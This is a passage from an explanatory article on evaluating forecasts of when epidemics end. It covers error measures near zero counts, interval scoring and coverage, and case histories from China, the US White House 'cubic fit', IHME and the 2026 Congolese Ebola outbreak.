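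Some tests use the wrong forecast horizon. If the model receives each day's actual count before it forecasts the next one, a 60-day test consists of 60 one-day forecasts. On a chart, these forecasts will follow the data closely, usually a day late, and repeating the previous day's count would produce almost the same line.

Pretrained models such as Chronos and TimesFM create a newer risk of leakage, because their training data may include the test series. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, deals with overlaps that developers report. Detecting unreported overlaps from the outside is an unsolved research problem, and it is harder for numbers than for text. Testing on data produced after the model was trained avoids the leak, but the forecaster has to wait for the outcome.

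A forecaster who adjusts a model after seeing its test score is using the test data for training, as Ma and colleagues did with their LSTM.

### Error measures near zero

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual count and averages the results. Its symmetric version (sMAPE) divides by the average of the forecast and the actual count. The table gives both for single days.

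| Forecast | Actual | Error in cases | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 200% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | undefined | 200% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined | 200% |

Under mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), an error of two cases is negligible at the peak and very large in the tail. MAPE is undefined on days with zero cases, which matter most for a forecast of zero, and software often drops those days without a warning. The study of notifiable diseases recorded "NA" when every month in the test period had zero cases, which at least shows readers that the value is missing.

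MAPE also favours low forecasts. A forecast of zero has an error of at most 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. If tomorrow's count is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 1, although the average count is 2.3. Choosing a model by its MAPE on small counts therefore favours models that predict early zero dates.

Li and colleagues chose sMAPE to test forecasts of case counts in the United States and other countries because it cannot exceed 200%. But when the actual count is 0, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 cases or 50. Panja and colleagues had to omit sMAPE for one dataset, and MASE, a scaled error described below, for two others at some forecast horizons, because the test counts contained so many zeros.

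The mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are measured in cases and can be calculated when counts are zero. Forecasting the median gives the lowest expected MAE, and forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected RMSE. From about day 101, the city's daily count is more likely than not to be zero, so forecasting zero every day gives the lowest expected MAE, even though about 13 cases are still to come. On day 107, when the expected count is 0.5, a forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.5, compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 0.5. The forecast of 0.5 has the lower RMSE, 0.71 compared with 0.87.

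RMSE squares each error, which gives most of the weight to the largest ones. If the test period includes the peak, RMSE is therefore a poor measure of how well the model forecasts the tail.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error of repeating the previous value over the training data. A result below 1 is supposed to mean that the model beat that rule. In the city, the count fell by an average of 17.8 a day during the 45 training days, mostly in the early weeks when counts were high. A forecast of 20 cases on a day with 5 therefore has an error of 15 and a MASE of 0.84, which looks like a success. Dividing instead by the rule's error on the test days avoids this problem.

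R², the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, is the least informative measure on a trending series. It compares the forecast with the average count over the test period, and when counts fall from 883 to 100, almost any forecast is better than that average. Repeating yesterday's count would give an R² of about 0.97 for the city, even with Poisson noise. An R² of 0.97 in a paper may therefore reflect only the epidemic's trend.

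### Scoring a range

A forecast with a range needs a score that covers the whole range. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to use such scores for epidemics, and the forecasting hubs adopted the weighted interval score (WIS). *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives the formula. For one prediction interval from l to u, the interval score is

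IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, so each case outside it costs 40 points. For K intervals and a median m, with an outcome y,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αk/2) × ISk] / (K + ½)

The score adds separate amounts for the width of the range, cases above it and cases below it, so the forecaster can see whether the range was too wide, too low or too high.

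The city's log-scale ARIMA forecast for day 20 has a median of 37 and a 95% interval from 15 to 89. If 40 cases occur, its WIS, calculated from that one interval, is 2.2. A forecast with the same median and an interval from 30 to 45 scores better, at 1.3. If 50 cases occur, the narrower forecast scores worse, 7.9 against 5.6, because 50 falls outside its interval. For a single-number forecast with no interval, the WIS equals the absolute error, so the WIS can also compare such forecasts with ones that have intervals.

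The WIS, like MAE, measures error in cases, so it can give a better score to a forecast that puts the end of the epidemic too early than to one that puts it too late. Suppose two forecasts have the city's rate of decline wrong by 0.01 a day, one too fast and the other too slow. On day 60 the true expected count is 5.1. The faster forecast gives 2.8 and the slower one gives 9.3, so their errors are 2.3 and 4.2 cases.

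Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring, so that errors by the same factor count equally. On European COVID-19 data, this changed the ranking of the models and put more weight on missed upswings, when counts were low, and less on missed peaks. That emphasis is right for someone worried about a rebound.

Zeros again require adding a constant a before taking the logarithm, and the choice of constant affects the score. If the forecast is 0.1 and no case occurs, the error is 0.095 with a = 1 and 4.6 with a = 0.001. Bosse and colleagues used 1 and suggest that a larger value, such as 10, may help when many forecast ranges include zero. They also warn against taking the logarithm of the finished score, which favoured overconfident models in their simulation.

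### Coverage during declines and turning points

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals, so it should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

Cramer and colleagues checked how often the 95% prediction intervals of 28 models contained the actual number of US COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The intervals from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast contained it 90% of the time, and those from the flat baseline did so 88% of the time. Three models were below 35%. All models tended to forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

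Cases were harder to forecast. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead from July 2020 to December 2021. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases. After repeated failures of this kind, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

As cases fell, most teams forecast too many. In January 2021, when American cases were dropping quickly, the combined forecast's 95% interval contained the actual national count only for predictions one week ahead. Intervals contained the actual count most often at the low points between waves, but many models kept predicting a decline there just before cases began to rise. A forecast's interval can therefore contain next week's count even when the forecast wrongly predicts a continued decline.

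Moss and colleagues' forecasts for Australia tended to be too high at the peaks of waves and too low at the ends. These errors may be related, with models underestimating how fast cases are falling early in a decline and later missing the slowdown. Missing the slowdown makes the predicted date of zero cases too early.

Forecast errors can be very large when a model misses a turning point. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* describes a forecast for Massachusetts made on 3 January 2022, five days before cases peaked. Its median for 31 January was 83,520 cases a day, with an 80% interval from 52,472 to 138,315, but the actual figure was 4,726. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* found that a transmission model and a simple autoregressive model both performed poorly at a turning point,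 though the simple model had lower errors and better coverage around the peak.

Newer results are better, mostly for diseases with a regular season or for short horizons. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, 90% intervals up to 14 days ahead often covered close to 90% of outcomes, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when influenza admissions rose earlier than expected. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports coverage close to the stated level for US COVID-19 forecasts up to four weeks ahead, though slightly too low for the widest intervals.

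Estimating the coverage of a model's prediction intervals takes many forecasts. Intervals that contain 95% of outcomes in the long run will contain at least nine of ten outcomes 91% of the time, but intervals with only 80% coverage will still do so 38% of the time. The ten weeks that Bracher and colleagues studied in Germany and Poland were enough to reveal a very bad model but not to confirm a good one, and they call their conclusions preliminary.

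### Comparing two models with few forecasts

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two models by subtracting one's error from the other's on each date and dividing the average difference by its standard error. If the differences over ten weekly forecasts average 2 cases, with a standard deviation of 5, the result is 2/(5/√10), or about 1.3, but significance with ten values requires about 2.3. With the same average and standard deviation, reaching significance would take about 25 independent forecasts.

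Forecasts made several weeks ahead aren't independent, because the periods they cover overlap. Of ten weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead, only three cover separate periods. A standard small-sample correction then multiplies the test statistic by 0.65, which reduces a value of 1.3 to 0.8. At a horizon of 60 days, a single epidemic provides almost no independent data for the test, however many daily forecasts the researchers count.

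*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 set of guidelines, recommends that researchers compare their results with a benchmark and justify the choice, and lists the Diebold-Mariano test as an option. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* didn't use the test because it was unclear how best to apply it to many models at once. With few forecasts, a list of which model did better on each date, and by how much, is less misleading than a p-value.

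### Replaying past declines

The only direct way to test a predicted date for reaching zero is to make the same kind of forecast for past declines whose outcome is known. This requires a collection of past epidemics, such as the regional series that Panja and colleagues made public. Their daily COVID-19 data for Australia cover 17 series, and 61% of the counts are zero, so they should contain declines that reached zero and some that didn't.

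The fairness of the test depends on which declines it includes. If the forecaster picks only epidemics that reached zero, the test contains no rebounds and even a poor model will look good. Cramer and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a test restricted to dramatic turning points favors models that always predict one. The forecaster should select declines with a rule that could have been applied at the time, such as "the weekly count has fallen to a quarter of its peak and is still falling", and include every series that met it. For each series, the model should receive only data up to the day the rule was met, in the version available that day.

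For each decline, the forecaster then uses the model to estimate the probability that the event, such as the first run of 14 days without a case, will have happened by day 30, day 60 and so on. Each probability is the share of simulated paths whose first-passage date falls by that day. The forecaster later records when the event happened, or that cases rose again first. Moss and colleagues calculated something similar for the Australian state of Victoria in September and October 2020, when the government had tied the easing of restrictions to thresholds for the 14-day average of cases. They reported, for each day ahead, the share of simulated paths that met the threshold. A government can check such a figure later, which it can't do with a forecast line that reaches zero on a chart.

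Suppose a model is tested on 20 past declines and gives a 95% chance of the event by its stated date in each. The event happened by then in 12 of them, or 60%, and cases rose again first in the other eight. The stated dates may have been close in those 12, and a paper that reported only those would look impressive. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is 0.36 for this model. A constant forecast of 60% would have scored 0.24, and lower is better. The share of declines that rebounded is therefore another baseline, although the forecaster should estimate it from different declines than the ones used for the test.

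With 12 successes in 20 declines, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and that range assumes the declines were independent. Declines in different places can end for the same reason. In early June 2022, Moss and colleagues forecast falling cases in all eight Australian states and territories, in line with recent counts. Genetic data then allowed them to estimate the advantage of a new variant, Omicron BA.5, and their next forecasts showed cases rising in all eight. Cases did rise later that month and peaked in July in every state and territory. A table of past declines would list eight rebounds, although they had one cause. No model fitted only to the case counts up to 31 May could have predicted these rebounds.

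### A checklist for a published zero date

1. **Event.** Find out whether the date refers to the first day without cases, an average below one or the last case, and whether it refers to reported or estimated cases.
2. **Last data point.** Check when the data end and whether the latest days were complete. Restrictions, testing or variants that changed afterwards are not in the forecast.
3. **Simple rule.** Estimate the halving time from the last few weeks, and multiply it by the number of halvings needed to get below one case a day (about 6.6 from 100, or 10 from 1,000). A large disagreement with the published date needs a reason.
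4. **Rest of the curve.** Extend the forecast past the date. If it turns negative, the model has no representation of an epidemic ending.
5. **Horizon tested.** Compare the distance to the date with the longest horizon in the paper's test. A seven-day test is no evidence for a date ten weeks away.
6. **Leaks.** Look for a split by date that came before any smoothing, scaling or cutting into windows.
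7. **Scores.** Ignore R² and look for the model's error next to a baseline's, on days with low counts. If MAPE is the only measure, ask what happened to the days with zero cases.
8. **Range.** Look for a probability of reaching the event by several dates, and for the coverage of earlier ranges from the same method.
9. **Rebounds.** Ask how many similar declines the forecasters replayed and in how many of them cases rose again. If they replayed none, the date is an untested extrapolation.

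## How earlier forecasts of zero turned out

Forecasters have been extending epidemic curves past the last data point to predict a decline since at least 1866. Of the forecasts in this section, only the Chinese one came from an LSTM. The Italian and New York forecasts described earlier used ARIMA, and most of the others used a polynomial, a bell-shaped curve or a growth curve. With each method, the forecaster reads a date or a total off the part of the curve that extends past the data. Most of the epidemics lasted longer than the curve predicted, often by months.

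### China, February 2020

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19*, made two forecasts for mainland China from data up to about 10 February, when the country had roughly 42,500 confirmed cases. One used an LSTM, and the other used a transmission model that moves people between four groups (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed) and allows for travel between provinces.

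The network was trained on the SARS epidemic of 2003 because COVID-19 had produced only a few weeks of counts. The training data were the daily changes in the running total for April to June 2003, adjusted using early estimates of how COVID-19 spreads and cut into three-day windows, each with the fourth day as its target. The network had 25 units, and so about 2,700 weights, for at most 88 windows. It was then given the Chinese counts for 22 January to 7 February and run forward for 80 days. From the fourth forecast day on, every input was one of the network's own forecasts.

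| Source | Total cases in mainland China | Compared with the official count |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, by the end of April | 95,811 | 16% higher |
| Transmission model | 122,122 (range 89,741–156,794) | 47% higher |
| Official count, 30 April 2020 | 82,874 | |

The official count comes from China Services Info's *May 1 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, which also reports no new cases on 30 April in Hubei, the province where the epidemic began. The National Health Commission's *April 30* (2020) reports four new cases across the mainland on 29 April, all of them imported. The World Economic Forum's *China reports no new coronavirus cases for first time since pandemic began* (2020) gives 22 May as the mainland's first day without a new confirmed case. Yang and colleagues had expected the epidemic to be nearing its end by late April, so their timing was good.

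Their totals were further off than the table suggests, because China had already counted about half of the cases when they made the forecast. The LSTM predicted about 53,000 more cases, and China recorded about 40,000. About 16,000 of the recorded cases came from a change on 12 February, when Hubei began to count patients diagnosed without a laboratory test. Without that change, the LSTM would probably have overestimated by more. The transmission model predicted nearly twice as many further cases as China recorded. Yang and colleagues had assumed an incubation period of seven days, but later evidence pointed to three. They found that a shorter period gives an earlier peak and a smaller epidemic.

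They call the match between the LSTM's curve and the reported cases remarkable. But they compared the two only for 22 January to 10 February, and the network's input included all but the last three of those days. They also concede that the SARS data were limited for longer-term prediction.

The network had no information about quarantine. It had learned from an epidemic that ended under strict isolation, so its forecast in effect assumed that COVID-19 would fall in the same way. The transmission model included the controls explicitly. It gave each person 15 contacts a day before the controls of 23 January and 3 afterwards, rising to 10 from 1 March on the assumption that some controls would remain. When Yang and colleagues delayed the controls by five days in the model, the national total rose to 351,874. When they eased the quarantine of Hubei, a second peak appeared there in March and the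 province's total rose from 59,578 to 73,180.

Other studies also found that the controls sustained the decline. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic trends based on SEIR and AI models*, found that lifting the closure of Wuhan would have doubled the outbreak in the rest of the mainland. *Effective mitigation strategy in early stage of COVID-19 pandemic in China* attributes the decline to limits on movement, centralised isolation and, later, screening for symptoms. Estimates of the size of the effect depend on the models, because no comparable part of China went without controls.

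The low counts did not last. On 29 April 2022, two years after the day with four imported cases, the mainland reported 1,424 new cases, of which 1,410 were local and 1,249 were in Shanghai, according to the National Health Commission's *April 30* (2022). No one could have predicted the Omicron variant from the case counts of early 2020.

### The "cubic fit", May 2020

On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers tweeted a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths on which a line labelled "cubic fit" fell to about zero by 15 May. A cubic fit is neither an ARIMA model nor an LSTM, but the long-range forecast of an ARIMA model with d = 4 also follows a cubic curve.

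Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, gives the formula in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020). With t as the day of the year,

log(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393·t³ + 0.00804·t² − 0.329·t − 0.865

The t³ term is negative and eventually outweighs the others, so the curve must fall steeply. The table shows the formula's results, calculated with the rounded coefficients that Lumley printed.

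| Date in 2020 | Deaths a day on the curve | Halving time on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 2,800 (peak) | |
| 5 May | 820 | 4 days |
| 15 May | 70 | 2.1 days |
| 20 May | 11 | 1.6 days |
| 25 May | 0.7 | under 1 day |

The formula still gives about 70 deaths a day on 15 May, which looks like zero on a chart that runs into the thousands. Its values are slightly negative from 27 May and settle at minus half a death a day because of the 0.5 added before taking the logarithm.

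The clearest problem with the cubic curve is how quickly its deaths halve. Infections cannot fall faster than infected people recover, so if people stay infectious for five days, infections take at least about 3.5 days to halve. Deaths fall more slowly still, because some patients die weeks after others infected on the same day. Within days of the tweet, the curve's deaths halve faster than that. Lumley points out that extending the curve backwards gives millions and then billions of deaths a day in December 2019, which is also impossible.

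On 15 May more than 1,000 Americans died and the total approached 87,000, according to Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020). Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, had explained to Vice why deaths were certain to continue into mid-May. The country was finding at least 20,000 new cases a day, and a patient could take about two weeks to die. If only 1% of those patients died, there would still be 200 deaths a day in mid-May. This information was public, but a curve fitted to past deaths can't use it.

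Kevin Hassett, the White House adviser behind the chart, defended it a week after the tweet. According to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Reopening the Coronavirus-Closed Economy* (2020), he said that the curve only smoothed data distorted by weekend reporting and that nobody had presented it as a forecast. He also said that someone outside a small modelling team had passed the chart to the *Washington Post* and mischaracterised it. The council's tweet had also described the curve as an aid to visualising the data.

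Lumley agrees that a cubic can be a reasonable way to smooth a series. But smoothing doesn't require extending the line past the last data point, as this chart did, alongside real forecasts. Vice also cites the *Washington Post*'s report that White House officials were relying on the cubic fit and other models in their decisions about reopening. If they used the part of the curve that lies in the future, they were treating it as a forecast, even if it was labeled as smoothing.

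### Zero deaths after 21 June

The other forecasts on that chart came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its first model, published on 26 March 2020, was also a fitted curve. It took the curve of deaths from places further along in the epidemic, mainly Hubei at first, and adjusted it for each American state based on when the state introduced social distancing. In mid-April it projected no deaths in the United States after 21 June, as CNN (2020) reported.

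According to KVIA's *Model predicts Covid-19 pandemic will ‘peter out’ by May*, IHME director Christopher Murray argued that distancing leads each case to infect less than one other, so keeping it up would essentially end transmission. He was right about the effect of distancing, but the date of zero also depends on how far below 1 the reproduction number (R) falls. New Deal democrat (2020), an economics blogger, describes an early April version of the model that forecast about 1,000 deaths a day at the end of the month. To fall below one a day by 21 June, deaths would have to halve ten times in about seven weeks, or once every five days. With a generation interval of five days, R would have to stay near 0.5 throughout the country for the whole period.

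IHME's forecast assumed social distancing, but its staff gave CNN different accounts of how long it would last. The website first said until 4 August, and a professor at the institute confirmed this by email. The website then said "full social distancing through May 2020". Murray said that other measures, such as testing, contact tracing, quarantine and border control, would prevent a resurgence after that. A later statement said that distancing would last until deaths fell below 0.3 per million, or about 100 a day in the United States. The forecasts of zero for July and August also assumed that nobody would bring the virus back in from another state or country.

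Outside experts mostly objected to the condition. William Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told CNN that that much control could not happen by the summer. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, called the assumption about reintroduction huge and probably unrealistic. Murray conceded that readers were wrong to take the zeros to mean no chance of a resurgence, and said that IHME should probably stop showing July and August.

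The projected totals moved a good deal in both directions:

| Date of forecast in 2020 | Projected US deaths by August |
|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 (38,000–162,000) |
| 1 April | about 94,000 |
| 5 April | 82,000 |
| 7 April | 60,000 |
| 4 May | 134,475 |
| 20 May | 143,357 (115,378–207,364) |

By 15 May the country had already passed the 81,000 deaths in the first forecast. Deaths did not end in June, and by the end of August about 183,000 Americans had died, within the range published on 20 May but well above its central figure. IHME explains in *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) that states had begun to lift their distancing rules, contrary to its assumption, and that deaths were staying at their peak for longer than expected in many places. By then it had linked the curve to a transmission model. It also says that it built the first model to forecast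 when hospitals would be fullest, not to predict the end of the pandemic.

*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) argues that critics were too quick to call the model a failure, because the model assumed that strict stay-at-home orders, school closures and the closure of non-essential businesses would last until 30 May. This is a fair defence of the June and July figures, but it doesn't explain the earlier errors. By late April it was clear that deaths would exceed 60,000, and people who died in April had mostly caught the virus before any state relaxed its rules.

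The forecasts were also wrong one day ahead, which policy changes two months later cannot explain. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's 95% prediction intervals with the deaths that each state reported the next day. On each day from 30 March to 2 April, reported deaths fell outside the interval in 51% to 76% of states, when about 5% was expected. The forecasts were too high on some days and too low on others. Coverage improved in April to between 74% and 100% of states, but Marchant and colleagues attributed this to wider intervals, since the central forecasts were no more accurate. After the revision in early May the intervals narrowed again, and coverage over the first four days fell to between 23% and 55%.

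New Deal democrat also noticed that the error bands on IHME's charts became narrower the further ahead they went, whereas ARIMA intervals widen. The bands narrowed because every curve the model allowed ended at zero. They reflected uncertainty about the curve's height and timing but not its shape, and the date of the last death depends almost entirely on the shape.

### Curves that fall as fast as they rise

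Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, compare IHME's method to Farr's law, the rule that an epidemic follows a bell curve. A forecaster shifts and stretches the curve to fit the data. In February 1866, William Farr, who compiled England's mortality statistics, saw that each four-week count of cattle plague in Britain was growing by a smaller factor than the last. He assumed this slowing would continue and predicted, in a letter to a newspaper, that the plague would soon peak and then fall away within months. Cases did fall from the spring, but Parliament had ordered the slaughter of infected cattle that February, so the decline is weak evidence for the rule.

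Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in 1990. They fitted a bell curve to the annual number of American cases from 1982 to 1987. The curve matched those counts closely, peaked in late 1988, fell to a low level by the mid-1990s and added up to about 200,000 cases. The actual total passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and half a million in 1995. A bell curve has three adjustable numbers (height, timing and width), and many such curves will closely fit six annual counts from a rising epidemic. Jewell and colleagues point out that several curves can also fit the early COVID-19 data and still differ greatly in how long the epidemic lasts and how many people die.

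In April 2020, a laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published predicted end dates for COVID-19 by country. It fitted the SIR model, a simple transmission model, to each country's reported cases and extended the curve. It predicted that 97% of all US cases would occur before the middle of May. The country had about 1.4 million cases by then and about 20 million by the end of the year. The usual objection to these dates is that real epidemic curves fall more slowly than they rise.

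This happens because an epidemic rises before people have changed their behaviour and falls while they are working to hold it back. Suppose each case in the invented city infected 2.5 others on the way up. With a generation interval of five days, cases then doubled every 3.8 days. On the way down R is 0.78, and cases halve every 14 days. A forecaster who assumes a symmetrical curve will expect cases to halve every 3.8 days too, and so to fall from 100 a day to one in 25 days instead of 93. That would require an R of 0.4.

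A simple transmission model has the same weakness if a forecaster fits it to reported cases and treats people's behaviour as fixed. Cases in the model can fall only because susceptible people run out, so if a lockdown reduces cases, the fitted model will have few people left to infect. It then cannot produce a second wave when the lockdown ends.

### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026

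The six-month scenarios for the Congolese Ebola outbreak, described at the start, went wrong in a different way because cases were not yet falling. A preprint posted in August 2026 made projections from the official reports up to 14 July, as Mwenebitu and colleagues did, using the same three scenarios with slightly different fits. The table compares its projected totals with the confirmed cases.

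| Date | Logistic | Gompertz | Constant 47.6 a day | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 2,535 | 3,031 | 3,502 | 5,458 a week later |
| 14 October 2026 | 2,623 | 3,787 | 6,361 | 9,144 two days earlier |
| 14 January 2027 | 2,624 | 3,942 | 10,839 | |

The count for 21 August comes from *UN says it’s too early to say Ebola in DR Congo has peaked*, an article by CIDRAP, the infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. By then the outbreak had already passed the six-month totals of both curves that level off, probably before the preprint appeared on 18 August. Even the scenario that assumed no improvement predicted too few cases, because cases averaged 89 a day between 14 July and 21 August, nearly twice the assumed rate.

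The preprint refitted the Gompertz curve to data ending on four earlier dates and compared each forecast with the count on 14 July. All four were too low, by 27% when the data ended about three weeks earlier and by 5.7% when they ended about six days earlier. The preprint said that its scenarios might understate the outbreak. The low end of a second Gompertz model's 95% range for January 2027 was also too low, at 1,948 cases, when officials had already confirmed 2,073.

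A forecast from the CDC in June had asked a different question. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated chains of infection from the first case and kept 500 simulated outbreaks that matched the assumed number of deaths by 24 May. They ran each one to 22 August with different shares of patients in isolation. Assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, the results were:

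| Patients isolated | Under 10,000 cases by 22 August | 20,000 cases or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% of simulations | 65% |
| 70% | 94% of simulations | 1% |

The official figures for 21 August were 5,458 cases and 2,606 deaths. The simulations with 70% of patients isolated matched the cases better than the deaths. Only about 7% of those simulations had between 2,000 and 4,000 deaths, and 90% had fewer than 2,000. The real outbreak was therefore worse than most of the simulations with high isolation, and the official count leaves out unconfirmed cases. The projections can't be judged right or wrong until someone measures the share of patients isolated, but they did include outbreaks of the size that occurred, which neither of the levelling curves did.

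The first claims of a decline came in September. According to CIDRAP, the health minister, Roger Kamba, said new cases had fallen from about 120 a day at the peak to nearly 80, but a World Health Organization official said it was too early to be confident that the peak had passed. Transmission in North Kivu province was still high, and most new cases there came from outside known chains of infection. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak slows as hotspots shift* (2026) reported that on 14 October the head of Africa CDC, Jean Kaseya, said the curve had been declining for two weeks. He also said the centre of the outbreak was moving from Ituri province to North Kivu and there were still large gaps in surveillance and contact tracing.

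The totals give only weak support for a fast decline. There were 7,258 confirmed cases in mid-September and 9,144 on 12 October.

| Period in 2026 | Average confirmed cases a day |
|---|---|
| 30 June to 14 July | 48 |
| 14 July to 21 August | 89 |
| 21 August to mid-September | 72 |
| Mid-September to 12 October | 70 |

The last two averages are too close together to give a halving time, so nobody could have calculated a credible date for zero from them. A decline in Ituri and a rise in North Kivu can also add up to a flat national total, and a model fitted to that total would project neither trend. At 70 cases a day, the count would pass 10,839 in early November, ten weeks before the projected date.

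### What separated the sound forecasts from the wrong ones

The forecasts differ in how they assumed the decline would proceed and in what happened to the controls that were holding infections down.

| Forecast | Model | Assumed decline | What happened to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, February 2020 | LSTM | Like SARS in 2003 | Largely stayed in place through April |
| Italy, April 2020 | ARIMA | Same number of cases fewer each day | Government relaxed them in May |
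| US, cubic fit | Polynomial on logarithms | Percentage fall grows every day | States began to relax them |
| US, IHME in April 2020 | Bell-shaped curve | Percentage fall grows every day | States began to relax them |
| DR Congo, July 2026 data | Logistic and Gompertz curves | Total levels off | Too weak to stop growth |

The Chinese forecast got the timing right mainly because China kept its controls. An LSTM is no better than a bell curve at predicting a government's decisions, and the same network would probably have given a similarly early date for the United States, which did not keep its controls. The forecast's success is therefore poor evidence that an LSTM can predict when another epidemic will end.

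Some forecasts assumed too fast a decline, which caused errors even where policy did not. The daily percentage fall keeps growing on a straight line, a bell curve or the cubic, so these curves reach zero soon after they turn down. Forecasts with a slower decline did better. New Deal democrat contrasts IHME's curve with one that the data scientist Youyang Gu published in late April, which sloped gently down to about 800 deaths a day on 1 June. Gu's forecast was far closer, as there were still more than 1,000 deaths on 15 May. A constant halving time gives a slower decline than a straight line, a bell curve or the cubic, but even that was too fast for Italy in the summer, when the decline stopped.

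How the forecasters stated their conditions also mattered. Mooring and colleagues named one measurable quantity, the share of patients isolated, and showed what happens at four values of it. A health official can compare those values with the share isolated in the wards. Different people gave CNN different versions of IHME's condition, and most readers saw the forecast as a line that reached zero in June.

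Several of the failures were detectable at the time. Wolfers ruled out the cubic fit ten days before the date it predicted for zero, using only the daily case count and the usual delay between infection and death. Marchant and colleagues found that IHME's intervals were too narrow using four days of its forecasts. The Ebola preprint's own test showed that its curve always came out too low, but its published scenarios still included two totals that the outbreak had almost certainly passed.
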